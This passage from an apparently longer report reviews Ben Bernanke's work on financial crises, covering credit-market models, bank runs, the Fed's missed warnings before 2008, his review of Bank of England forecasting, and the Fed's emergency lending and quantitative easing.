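The debt hasn't changed, so the owners bear the whole loss, and the firm's net worth halves. At five times net worth, the firm can now hold only 50 in assets, so it must sell 40 of its 90, and a 10% fall in prices has halved its size. If the firm had started with debt of only 50, the same fall would have reduced its net worth from 50 to 40, and at its original ratio of two it could still have held 80 in assets.

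The decline accelerates if many firms sell at once, because prices fall again. A second fall of 10% would leave our firm with assets of 45, debt of 40 and net worth of 5, enough to support assets of just 25. Firms selling equipment also aren't ordering any, so their suppliers lose income and become weaker borrowers too. The loop runs in reverse during a boom, when rising prices make borrowers look safer and lenders become more generous.

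Real lenders rarely apply a fixed limit like this. In the full model, from *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, 1999), a weakened firm can still borrow but has to pay more. The extra cost above the safe interest rate, called the external finance premium, rises as the firm's net worth falls relative to the value of its capital. In our example, where net worth drops from 20% of assets to 11%, the firm wouldn't have to sell 40 immediately. It would face a higher premium, invest less, and rebuild its net worth over time out of profits. The first shock would be smaller than in the table, but the slump would last longer.

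The 1999 model also has prices that adjust slowly, delays in investment, and firms with different access to credit. Sims (2020) explains in the lecture notes *Advanced Macro* that the borrowing problem applies to a firm's entire stock of capital, not only to new investment. This strengthens the mechanism, because a fall in asset prices affects the financing of everything the firm already owns.

Tests of the accelerator have generally supported it. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist found in 1996 that small manufacturers' borrowing rose and fell with the economy more than large ones' did, as one would expect if small firms pay higher and less stable premiums. *Monetary Policy in an Estimated DSGE Model with a Financial Accelerator*, a Bank of Canada paper, uses US data from after 1979 to compare a model with and without the mechanism. The accelerator seems to matter for investment, but its importance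 for total output depends on the kind of shock.

In *Risk Shocks*, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno (2014) built the accelerator into a larger model and concluded that the most important driver of the business cycle was change in how risky individual businesses are. This claim goes much further than Bernanke and Gertler's original one, and it depends on the rest of the model being right.

The 1999 model can describe a slow tightening of credit but not a panic. The three economists solved it by approximating the economy's behaviour near its normal state, and Bernanke (2018) acknowledged in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* that this rules out sudden, very large shifts.

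### Bank runs and the 2022 Nobel Prize

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of bank panics in 1983, the same year as Bernanke's paper. The model starts from how banks serve both savers, who want to be able to get their money at short notice, and borrowers, who need long-term loans for houses and factories. Banks can do this because in normal times only a few savers need their money on any given day.

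The same arrangement makes the bank fragile. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 and the bank lends the money out for ten years. The loans are sound, but the bank would get only $70,000 for them if it had to sell them this week. As long as most people leave their money in the bank, everybody is safe. If everyone tries to withdraw at once, the first 70 get their money and the last 30 get nothing. It therefore makes sense for a depositor to stay only if she expects most of the others to stay too. If enough depositors expect a run, their withdrawals cause one, so a rumour can destroy a healthy bank.

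Deposit insurance prevents bank runs because depositors who know that the government will repay them have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. Since the run never starts, the insurance may cost very little. A lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to solvent institutions during a panic, can have a similar effect by letting a bank raise cash without selling its loans in a hurry. Both protections can also encourage moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear the loss.

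Calomiris and Kahn (1991) argued that lenders discipline a badly run bank through their right to withdraw their money at once. On this view, many runs are justified responses to bad management rather than accidents.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), which awards the economics prize, traced modern research on banking crises to three articles that Bernanke, Diamond and Dybvig wrote in the early 1980s. In its announcement, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022), the Academy called their explanation of why it is vital to avoid bank collapses an important finding. That explanation depends on both lines of work. Diamond and Dybvig showed how a sound bank can fail, which gave Bernanke's theory the account it needed of why banks are so prone to collapse. Bernanke showed why a failure harms people who never dealt with the bank, when it might otherwise have been a misfortune only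 for the bank's customers. According to Economics Observatory's *Banking crises*, the lesson for governments is that they should not let banks collapse and should keep lending going in a crisis.

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2022) says the world has managed later crises better thanks to the laureates' research. That may give the research too much credit. Bernanke himself wrote in 2018 that the response to the 2008 crisis drew on nineteenth-century authors, above all Walter Bagehot, the English journalist who set out how a central bank should lend in a panic.

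### Panic or household debt in 2008?

The second crisis Bernanke studied was the recession of 2007 to 2009, in which he had been a leading participant. Economists broadly agree that trouble in housing and credit caused it, but they disagree about why it was so deep. Atif Mian and Amir Sufi stress household debt. Families had borrowed heavily against their homes, and they cut their spending when house prices fell. Bernanke put more weight on panic among the institutions that fund lenders.

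The runs of 2008 were mostly by large investors. Banks and other lenders had come to rely on them for short-term loans, which, unlike ordinary deposits, no government insured. When these investors began to worry about risky mortgages, they stopped renewing the loans, and lenders had to sell assets and turn borrowers away. The panic then spread to securities backed by credit card debt and car loans, which had little to do with housing.

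In the 2018 paper, Bernanke collected 75 daily financial series for 2006 to 2012. He used factor analysis, which reduces many series to the few common movements behind them. Four movements accounted for about 85% of the variation and matched four stages of the crisis: the collapse of confidence in housing and mortgages, the strain in short-term funding, the flight from other kinds of credit, and the weakening of the banks.

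He then tested how well these factors predicted 11 monthly measures of the economy, including output, employment and retail sales. Each prediction also used the measure's own recent values. The two panic factors, funding and non-mortgage credit, improved the predictions for nine of the 11 measures at the 1% significance level. The exceptions were housing starts and inflation. The two balance-sheet factors, housing and bank solvency, helped with only one measure. In simulations of industrial production, the path based on non-mortgage credit had a correlation of 0.90 with actual production, against 0.41 for the path based on housing.

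The timing of job losses also supports Bernanke's view. In his Nobel lecture, he noted that the economy lost fewer than 1.2 million jobs in the eight months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and nearly 5.4 million in the eight months that began with its failure. House prices had peaked more than two years before Lehman failed.

When Bernanke presented the paper, Jay Shambaugh objected that its method favours panic as an explanation because household finances change too slowly to show up well in a test of month-to-month movements. Panic would show up just as poorly in a study like Mian and Sufi's, which compares parts of the country, because the whole country shared it. Gertler replied that he and Gilchrist had combined both kinds of evidence and still found financial distress more important, although households mattered more in their results than in Bernanke's.

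Bernanke conceded much of this in the paper. He also pointed to a second test that used simpler measures, in which a measure of investors' reluctance to hold corporate bonds was the best predictor, but late mortgage payments also helped to predict eight of the 11 economic measures at the 5% level. This result is much less one-sided than the main one and probably closer to the truth. Aikman and colleagues (2018) attributed around half of the shortfall in output to the earlier rise in household debt. The economist Raghuram Rajan cited their study in reply to Bernanke.

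The argument continued in public between Bernanke and Paul Krugman, in what Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* (2018) reports as "the battle of the beards". Bernanke ended up defending a fairly modest claim, that the panic was not irrelevant to the recession. His evidence easily supports that, but it is weaker support for the stronger claim in his paper, that panic was probably the main reason the recession was so deep.

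He also had a personal stake in the answer. If panic caused most of the damage, the unpopular bank rescues he helped lead in 2008 protected ordinary workers as well as bankers. Rajan read the paper partly as an explanation of why those rescues were necessary, and agreed that they were. Bernanke had held similar views about credit for 25 years before the crisis, so he did not invent the theory to defend his record. But studies by people who weren't involved in the rescues still deserve more weight.

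Rajan's main regret was that Bernanke had not asked what made the financial system so fragile. The spark may have been hard to predict, he wrote, but "the dry timber was well and truly piled up". Bernanke's research explains how a financial shock spreads and why it does so much harm, but it is much less useful for recognising the danger beforehand. In his reply to Rajan, Bernanke accepted that a large part of the financial system had been vulnerable to runs, with too little capital and oversight.

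## What did the Fed under Bernanke fail to see coming?

Rajan's remark about dry timber applies to Bernanke's years in office as well as to his research. Bernanke knew more than almost anyone about what happens once lenders panic, and from 2005 to 2007 he held two of the best posts for seeing a panic coming, but he missed it. The reasons matter because Daniela Amodei hopes he will help Anthropic anticipate economic shocks as well as respond to them.

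### House prices in 2005 and 2006

On 29 July 2005, a CNBC interviewer asked Bernanke, then President Bush's chief economic adviser, for the worst case if house prices fell substantially across the country. He declined to give one, saying "I guess I don't buy your premise," according to *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits*, a collection by the Washington think tank CEPR. He thought prices would more likely level off, slowing consumer spending a bit. CEPR dates the interview to 1 July, but *Bernanke*, a blog post by Calculated Risk (2005) from the evening of the 29th, quotes Reuters' account of it as that day's news.

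His reason was that house prices had never fallen nationwide in the United States. That was roughly true of the decades since the Second World War, but not of the early 1930s, the period Bernanke had studied most closely.

In *The Economic Outlook*, his October testimony to Congress, Bernanke (2005) said that house prices had risen by nearly 25% in two years. He saw more speculation in some areas, but said that nationally the price increases "largely reflect strong economic fundamentals", such as growth in jobs and incomes. Four days later, Bush nominated him to chair the Fed.

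Bernanke had reason to sound cheerful as the president's adviser, but he stayed calm about housing after he became Fed chair. In February 2006 he expected it "to cool but not to change very sharply", according to Wrightson (2006), a research firm that follows the Fed. That May, when home sales were already falling, he saw "at worst, an orderly decline", though he added that the decline could speed up (Wrightson 2006).

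Others were more worried. In June 2005, days after Bernanke left the Fed's board for the White House, five Fed economists briefed the policy committee on housing. In the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), Joshua Gallin compared prices with rents and thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. Richard Peach, of the New York Fed, was less concerned. Outside the Fed, CEPR's *Do Bubbles Bother Bernanke?* (November 2005) warned of a dangerous bubble.

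CEPR was right about the housing bubble, but its economist Dean Baker began warning of it in 2002, and prices rose for another four years. Anyone who sold a house on that first warning missed those gains, and a central bank that acted on it would also have moved years early.

### The testimony of March 2007

By early 2007 the trouble had reached subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. On 28 March, Bernanke (2007) told Congress in *The economic outlook* that the effect on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained".

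People usually quote the phrase without its context. Bernanke also expressed serious doubt about lenders' standards and warned that the housing slump could be worse than expected, perhaps because of subprime. But variable-rate subprime loans were just under 10% of all mortgages, most other borrowers were still paying on time, and employers were still hiring. The Fed had held its interest rate at 5.25% since the previous June, and its main worry was inflation.

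The arithmetic seemed to support him. Americans owed roughly $10 trillion on their homes. If variable-rate subprime loans made up a tenth of that, a fifth of them defaulted and lenders recovered half the money, they would lose $100 billion. In July Bernanke told the Senate that some estimates of the losses ran from $50 billion to $100 billion, which the financial system was large enough to absorb.

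New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, filed for bankruptcy five days after the March testimony. In August, investors began to pull short-term funding from anything connected with mortgages. When Bernanke next testified before the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess "has not been contained", according to the committee's record. In December, Bernanke still told colleagues privately that he did not expect any major financial institution to come near insolvency, according to Fed transcripts. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed three months later, and Lehman Brothers six months after that.

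House prices eventually fell by more than a quarter from their 2006 peak, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. The official inquiry put the loss of household wealth at nearly $11 trillion, more than a hundred times the highest loss Bernanke had mentioned to the Senate. Little of that was money lost on subprime loans, so the Fed had learned little about the coming damage by adding up those loans.

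### Why the Fed missed the danger

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. In January 2011, six of its ten members concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They blamed bankers and regulators, and singled out the Fed for failing to set prudent standards for mortgages.

Part of the reason is that the Fed's economic models largely left out the financial sector. In its main model, a fall in house prices did harm mostly by making families poorer. If families cut their yearly spending by 4 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lose, a family whose house loses $50,000 in value spends $2,000 less a year. A central bank can offset much of that by cutting interest rates. In August 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, presented a simulation in which house prices fell by 20% and prompt rate cuts kept the damage small. People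 at the Fed had therefore considered a fall in house prices, but they had not modeled investors refusing to fund the lenders.

This failure is awkward for Bernanke, who had spent his career studying the link between credit and slumps. His 1999 model was little help because it dealt with weak borrowers and left out weak banks. In a lecture at Princeton in 2010, he called the crisis much more a failure of economic engineering and management than of economic science. That seems fair, since economists had understood bank runs for decades, but as Fed chairman he shared responsibility for the engineering and management.

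Supervision was also split among agencies. States licensed many mortgage companies, one federal agency supervised savings banks, another supervised national banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw the big investment banks. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Bernanke told the March 2007 hearing the Fed could write rules for all mortgage lenders but could not enforce them on most, which were not banks under its jurisdiction. He also feared that clumsy rules would make it harder for people to buy or refinance homes.

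These were real difficulties, but they don't excuse the delay. A 1994 law gave the Fed the power to write such rules, but the Fed did not issue broad ones until July 2008, after lenders had made the worst loans.

Officials had also believed that the new system of mortgage finance was safer. Lenders now bundled home loans into bonds and sold them to investors all over the world, a practice called securitisation. In 2005 remarks reproduced by the Journal of Accountancy, Alan Greenspan, Bernanke's predecessor, argued that securitisation and nationwide banking made falling house prices less likely to disrupt lending. Securitisation did spread the losses, but as Bernanke explained in a 2012 lecture, nobody knew who held the bad loans, so investors backed away from everyone.

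They could do so quickly because much of the funding was very short-term. In a repo, a firm sells bonds and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day, which amounts to an overnight loan. Regulators had no complete figures for this market. The commission found that at the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its owners' money, owed $383.6 billion, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, which its lenders could refuse to renew on any morning. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the owners' stake.

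Three of the commission's four dissenters, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, pointed out that housing bubbles had also grown in countries with quite different rules, so weak American regulation could not fully explain the bubble in the United States. This is a good argument about what caused the bubble, but it doesn't explain why the Fed underestimated the consequences.

The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies that pushed lenders towards riskier borrowers. The majority had evidence against this. Among borrowers with weak credit scores, 6.2% of those whose loans the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed were seriously behind on their payments by the end of 2008. The figure was 28.3% for those whose loans Wall Street had securitised.

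Bernanke accepted much of the criticism of the Fed. In his 2015 memoir, he wrote that he and his colleagues had not foreseen that subprime losses could set off an old-fashioned panic in an unfamiliar form.

### Should a central bank act against a bubble?

If the Fed had recognised the housing bubble in 2005, it could have raised interest rates further to restrain house prices, which economists call leaning against the wind. Or it could have waited for the crash and then cut rates to limit the economic damage.

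Bernanke had taken a position on this long before. In papers of 1999 and 2001, he and Mark Gertler argued that a central bank should ignore asset prices except where they change the outlook for inflation. They added a stock market bubble to a version of their financial accelerator model and tried out different rules for setting interest rates, which had roughly this form:

interest rate = normal rate + *b* × expected inflation + *s* × percentage by which stock prices exceed their normal level

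Here expected inflation is measured relative to its target. If *b* is 2, the central bank raises its rate by two percentage points when expected inflation rises by one, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. If *b* is 1.01, the same rise hardly changes the real cost of borrowing. If *s* is 0.1, stock prices 10% above normal add one percentage point to the rate.

The rule with *b* at 2 and *s* at zero worked well. A bubble makes people richer and raises their spending, which pushes up expected inflation, so the central bank tightens without having to decide whether stocks are overpriced. When the rule instead combined a weak response to inflation with a response to stock prices, people expected higher rates, the value of sound investments fell, and output dropped while the bubble was still growing.

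Bernanke, by then a Fed governor, added practical reasons in a 2002 speech. A central bank rarely knows better than investors what an asset is worth, and its interest rate affects everybody. If speculators are bidding up flats in Miami while carmakers in Detroit are laying people off, a rate high enough to stop the speculators will hurt the carmakers too. He wanted the Fed to use regulation to address financial risks and interest rates to manage inflation and jobs.

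After 2008, waiting to clean up after a bubble burst looked complacent to many economists. The cleanup had proved very expensive, and the 1999 model left out financial panics, so it understated the damage from a burst bubble. John Taylor of Stanford argued that the Fed had fueled the housing boom by keeping rates too low after 2001. Jeremy Stein, a Fed governor, argued in 2013 that regulators cannot watch every place where risk builds up, but a higher interest rate "gets in all of the cracks".

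Bernanke replied to the first of these criticisms in January 2010 by comparing countries. Differences in monetary policy explained only about 5% of the variation in how fast their house prices had risen, while inflows of foreign money explained about 31%. He concluded that better regulation was the right response to bubbles, though he was now willing to use interest rates if regulation fell short.

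Sweden's experience supports Bernanke. Its central bank raised its rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, partly because it was worried about household debt. Inflation then fell well below target, and by 2015 the bank had cut its rate below zero.

Bernanke probably has the stronger argument on interest rates. But his division of labour only works if somebody uses the regulatory tools, and before 2008 the Fed had one of the most important ones and didn't use it.

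### The review of the Bank of England's forecasts

Fifteen years later, in July 2023, the Bank of England's governing body asked Bernanke to review how the Bank made and used its forecasts. UK inflation had peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, far above what the Bank had predicted. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank was too confident that the public would keep expecting low inflation.

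For *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke and his assistants held about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks. He also sat in on the meetings where the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, made its November 2023 decision. He found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had everyone else's. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable given the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks.

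He was harsher about the Bank's software and models. Key software was out of date, and staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. The main model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, which staff had patched over the years. Staff spent so much time producing the next quarterly forecast that they had little left to find out why the last one was wrong.

Bernanke also criticised what he called incrementalism. Staff started each forecast from the previous one, made small changes, and used their own judgement to correct the models' predictions. If a model keeps predicting too little wage growth and staff keep adding half a point by hand, the published forecast may look reasonable for years while nobody asks what is wrong with the model.

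Bernanke's main advice on method was to use scenario analysis, planning for several detailed scenarios instead of one central forecast. Economists change an assumption, such as the price of energy or how strongly wages respond to inflation, and rerun the forecast to see what would happen if the assumption held, whether or not they expect it to.

This can help a committee decide how much to guard against a worse outcome. Suppose the central forecast has inflation back at 2% in two years, but a scenario with higher energy prices has it at 4%. The committee might set its rate slightly higher than the central forecast requires, accepting a little less growth for some protection against higher inflation.

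Scenarios can also help explain old mistakes. Staff rerun a past forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, and any remaining error must have some other cause. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which Bernanke's advice prompted, includes such an exercise. Inflation peaked more than 8 percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts. Energy prices accounted for about half of the gap, and other global factors for most of the rest. But these shocks could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and the Bank's forecasts of wages and inflation after 2022 were repeatedly too low. The Bank also found that it had been overpredicting unemployment since 2015.

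Bernanke made 12 recommendations. He wanted the committee to publish selected scenarios, give the central forecast less prominence, and drop its fan charts, which show the likely range of outcomes as widening coloured bands. He advised the Bank to improve its software and models first.

### What the Bank has changed since

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations of Bernanke's review on the day it came out. The central forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement". According to *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025), it is now a projection that most members consider a reasonable baseline. Since November 2025, each member has also had space in the minutes to explain their own view. The Bank has kept the fan charts for now, against Bernanke's advice, but members no longer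 adjust them by judgement.

The biggest departure came in April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month set out three scenarios and no central forecast. In June, committee member Taylor (2026) argued in *Central reservations* that the Bank may choose not to publish a central forecast but still has to make one, because a scenario needs a baseline to depart from. He added that households and firms usually need some idea of what is most likely.

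Taylor pointed out a problem with the scenarios. They drew on three assumptions about energy prices and three about how strongly wages and other prices would react, giving nine possible combinations. The Bank had published only three, pairing the two mildest assumptions, the two middle ones and the two most severe, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from energy. When Taylor plotted all nine, the energy shock accounted for most of the difference in the first year, and the reaction of wages and prices mattered more in the second and third.

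By November the Bank had settled on an approach closer to what Bernanke recommended. The Bank of England's latest *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection, in which inflation rises to around 5% by mid-2027, and two other scenarios. In one, energy prices jump again and wages follow. In the other, consumers and businesses cut back enough to prevent that.

It is too early to tell whether any of this has improved the forecasts. Taylor said in June that the visible changes were only a small part of what Bernanke had recommended, and that staff were still rebuilding the models. From February 2025 to February 2026, the Bank's forecasts still tended to err in one direction.

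### Bernanke's own errors by the same standard

In the review, Bernanke wrote that repeated misses in the same direction are "a particularly strong signal" that forecasters should rethink their model of the economy. His own misses before the crisis fit this pattern. He first expected no national fall in house prices, then an orderly decline, then contained damage. Each time he adjusted his view a little to match the bad news but kept assuming that a housing slump would not break the financial system. He later warned the Bank of England about this kind of incrementalism.

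Some allowance for hindsight is fair. The Bank of England's *Forecast errors*, a 2013 speech, points out that we only observe the crises that people didn't foresee. When officials spot a danger and prevent it, they get no credit because no crisis happens. But this doesn't help Bernanke much on housing, because Fed economists had raised the question of whether it was overvalued with the policy committee in 2005.

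Scenario analysis might not have helped Bernanke either. The CNBC interviewer asked him to consider a scenario of that kind, and he rejected the premise. Mishkin did analyze a large fall in house prices, but the results were reassuring because the model did not include a panic. Someone had to suggest that investors might stop lending to banks, and few people were better qualified to do so than Bernanke.

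His record therefore gives Anthropic little reason to rely on him for predictions, such as how many office jobs AI will replace by 2030. It gives more reason to expect him to ask what a forecast leaves out and whether anyone has checked earlier forecasts. The best evidence for that is a single review of another institution's mistakes, which he wrote ten years after leaving office.

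## What did Bernanke do when the crisis came, and did it work?

Bernanke was late to see the crisis, but he had spent much of his career studying how to respond to one. He started from a rule that Walter Bagehot set out in 1873 for central banks facing a panic. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* quotes a modern version by Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, under which central banks lend early and without limit to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high rates.

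The lending has to be unlimited because people stop withdrawing their money only when they are sure it won't run out. The borrower has to be solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes. An insolvent firm will probably fail even with a loan, and the loan lets the first creditors to act get their money out at the expense of the others. Collateral protects the central bank if the borrower defaults. A high interest rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere and gives the rest a reason to repay once the panic passes.

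Bagehot wrote about banks whose assets other bankers could value. In 2008, many of the firms in trouble were not banks, and nobody could confidently value their mortgage bonds.

### The first loans and Bear Stearns

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Fed's initial response "anemic" and says the Fed did nothing for over a week. This is a little harsh, since the Fed put $38 billion of extra cash into the money market on 10 August. On 17 August the Fed made its standing loans to banks cheaper and extended their term to 30 days.

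Few banks took up the offer, because they feared that anyone who found out would think they were in trouble. In December the Fed began to auction loans instead, through the Term Auction Facility. Many banks borrow at once in an auction, so none stands out. They also wait a few days for the cash, which shows that they don't need it immediately.

Many foreign banks had bought American mortgage bonds with short-term dollar loans, and their own central banks could not create dollars to lend them. The Fed therefore lent dollars to those central banks in exchange for their currencies. The central banks then lent the dollars to their own banks and took the risk that a bank would not repay.

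The table shows the Fed's main lending programmes. The amounts come from GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

| Programme | Announced | Peak lending | What it was meant to keep going |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term Auction Facility | December 2007 | $493 billion | Short-term funding for banks |
| Dollar swap lines | December 2007 | $586 billion | Dollar funding for foreign banks |
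| Term Securities Lending Facility | March 2008 | $236 billion | Dealers' borrowing against mortgage bonds |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | March 2008 | $130 billion | Overnight funding for investment banks |
| Loans to buy paper from money market funds | September 2008 | $152 billion | Withdrawals from money market funds |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | October 2008 | $348 billion | Companies' short-term borrowing |
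| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | November 2008 | $48 billion | Consumer and small-business credit |

Bear Stearns ran out of cash in the week of 10 March 2008. That Friday, the Fed made a $13 billion loan, through the bank JPMorgan Chase, to keep it open until the weekend. JPMorgan then agreed to buy Bear, but did not want about $30 billion of its mortgage assets. The Fed lent $29 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane, to buy them. This stretched Bagehot's idea of good collateral, because the loan was secured by assets that JPMorgan had declined to take on.

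That same weekend the Fed opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility to the other investment banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil*, it was the first time since the Great Depression that firms outside the banking system could borrow directly from the Fed. Bernanke had decided that a run on an investment bank could do the kind of damage he had found in the bank failures of the 1930s.

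### Lehman Brothers

By Thursday 11 September, Lehman Brothers was nearly unable to pay its debts. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, described the next four days in his testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter, 2010). On Friday evening the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, told the heads of the big banks there would be no public money. By Sunday the banks had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's hardest-to-sell assets so that the British bank Barclays could buy the rest.

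The plan failed because Barclays could not guarantee Lehman's trades until the purchase was complete. Without that guarantee, Lehman's trading partners would leave on Monday morning. British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on the guarantee first, and the authorities refused to waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on 15 September.

Bernanke has said since October 2008 that the Fed had no legal way to save Lehman. The law let the Fed lend to such a firm only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction of the Reserve Bank". Under oath at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* hearing (2010), he said New York Fed officials had told him Lehman lacked the collateral to borrow enough to survive the run. By his account, a loan would have gone to creditors who were pulling out their money, the firm would have failed anyway, and taxpayers would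 have lost tens of billions of dollars.

Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, rejects this account. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, went through Lehman's finances and started with the worst case. On reasonable valuations, Lehman had assets of about $570 billion and debts of about the same amount. But $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so even if every other creditor demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed:

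$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion

That would have left the Fed with $115 billion more in collateral than it had lent. Ball thinks about $88 billion would in practice have kept Lehman open for weeks or months, and he finds that Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility already accepted as collateral.

These sums depend heavily on what the assets were worth. Ball puts Lehman's net worth between −$2 billion and $13 billion. Money and Banking, which is sceptical of his case, cites an estimate by William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of between −$100 billion and −$200 billion. If that is right, the worst-case cushion of $115 billion shrinks to $15 billion or becomes an $85 billion shortfall. The bankruptcy destroyed some of the firm's value, so later figures cannot establish what Lehman was worth that Sunday.

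Ball has stronger evidence about how officials made the decision. He found no sign in the records that they had checked whether Lehman's collateral was sufficient, or that legal worries had stopped them from lending. When Bernanke (2008) first explained the failure to the Senate, eight days later, he said that the Fed and Treasury "declined to commit public funds" and that investors had had time to prepare, but he did not mention the law. He told the commission in 2010 that he had left this out because admitting the Fed was powerless might have deepened the panic, and that he regretted the omission. The commission then asked him in writing how many dollars short Lehman's collateral had been, and according to Ball, he did not answer.

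Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, gave a more mixed account at the Fed's meeting on 16 September. In a transcript quoted by Fortune (2014), he said that without Treasury money "we had no choice", but also that "we took a calculated bet".

The most likely explanation is that Paulson had ruled out public money, Fed officials went along with him, and they had no plan ready when Barclays dropped out. The legal argument probably became more important afterwards than it was that weekend. Bernanke may well have believed what his staff told him, but the Fed should have produced a calculation that others could check for a decision this large.

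Sceptics have a strong case that a loan to Lehman would not have prevented the worst of the crisis. Money and Banking cites an estimate that US financial firms were together short more than $900 billion of capital by the end of July 2008, and Lehman was not among the ten with the biggest shortfalls. If the Fed had saved Lehman, another firm would probably have needed help soon. A rescue could still have bought time to wind Lehman down in an orderly way.

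### AIG and the funding markets

The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The company had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage bonds, and as the bonds lost value it had to hand over more and more cash to show that it could pay. If AIG had failed, those banks would have lost their protection just when they needed it.

The terms were harsh at first. Bernanke told the Senate that the interest rate was over 11%, that AIG had to replace its chief executive, and that the government would receive a 79.9% stake. But the collateral was AIG itself, and Baxter argued that its insurance businesses were sound and fully secured the loan. Ball replies that the shares were hard to value and might have been worth less than the loan, which would have made AIG a riskier borrower than Lehman.

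The AIG rescue also grew well beyond a loan. The Fed and the Treasury together authorised $182.3 billion, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), and lowered the loan's interest rate within two months. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* (2014) classifies the help as a capital injection as well as emergency lending, and Bagehot's rule covers only the lending.

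The panic had meanwhile reached money market funds, which many Americans treated like bank accounts. One large fund held Lehman's debt, and on 16 September it could no longer pay investors the expected dollar per share. People pulled their money out of other funds too. This hurt ordinary companies, because the funds were big buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that firms sell to cover wages and supplies. A profitable manufacturer that borrowed for 30 days at a time might find no one to lend to it when its debt came due.

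The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, while the Fed lent banks the money to buy commercial paper from those funds. From October the Fed also financed purchases of new commercial paper directly from companies. Total emergency lending passed $1 trillion in late 2008, and by then the Fed was doing much of the lending that private lenders normally did in the American money market.

### Near-zero rates and quantitative easing

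Between September 2007 and April 2008, the Fed cut its interest rate from 5.25% to 2%. It left the rate there on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman failed, a decision Bernanke later called a mistake. The Fed then cut the rate by a full percentage point in October, half of it in a joint move with other central banks, and in December lowered its target to between 0 and 0.25% (Bernanke 2012).

The short-term interest rate the Fed normally controlled was close to its floor. The Fed could not cut it much further, because people can hold cash, which pays zero, instead of lending at a loss. But rates on mortgages and corporate bonds were still well above their floors.

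To bring those down, the Fed used quantitative easing, which means creating money to buy large amounts of long-term bonds. The extra demand raises bond prices, which lowers their yields. A bond that pays $40 a year forever yields 4% if it costs $1,000, but only 3.2% if it costs $1,250. Investors who sell to the Fed then buy other bonds and shares, which raises those prices too.

The Fed announced the first purchases in November 2008 and eventually bought $1.25 trillion of mortgage bonds. The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage was about 6% just before the announcement and about 5% by early 2009. That drop saves around $125 a month on a $200,000 loan. Two more rounds followed, in 2010 and 2012. By the time Bernanke left office, the Fed's assets had grown from around $900 billion before the crisis to about $4.1 trillion.

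The Fed combined the purchases with forward guidance, which means telling the public how long it expects to keep rates low. If investors believe the short-term rate will stay near zero for three years, they will accept a lower return on a three-year bond today.

In *The New Tools of Monetary Policy* (2020), Bernanke reviewed the evidence on both tools and concluded, according to Brookings' summary, that together they can do about as much as cutting the short-term rate by another three percentage points. He was judging his own policy, and the estimate depends on what interest rate would be normal in a healthy economy.

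Kuttner (2018), in *Outside the Box*, separates the effects on financial markets, on institutions and on the whole economy. Bond prices show traders' reactions to an announcement within minutes, but economists need a model to estimate the effect on jobs, and the evidence there is much weaker. A sceptical article from the Cato Institute points out that Fed officials used to set policy in quarter-point steps, while nobody can say with similar precision what a given purchase of bonds will do.

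### The stress tests of 2009

By early 2009 the panic in the funding markets had eased, but investors still doubted the big banks. From February to May the Fed and two other regulators ran a stress test on the 19 largest US bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The regulators calculated whether each company would survive a specified bad scenario. More than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the test for ten weeks.

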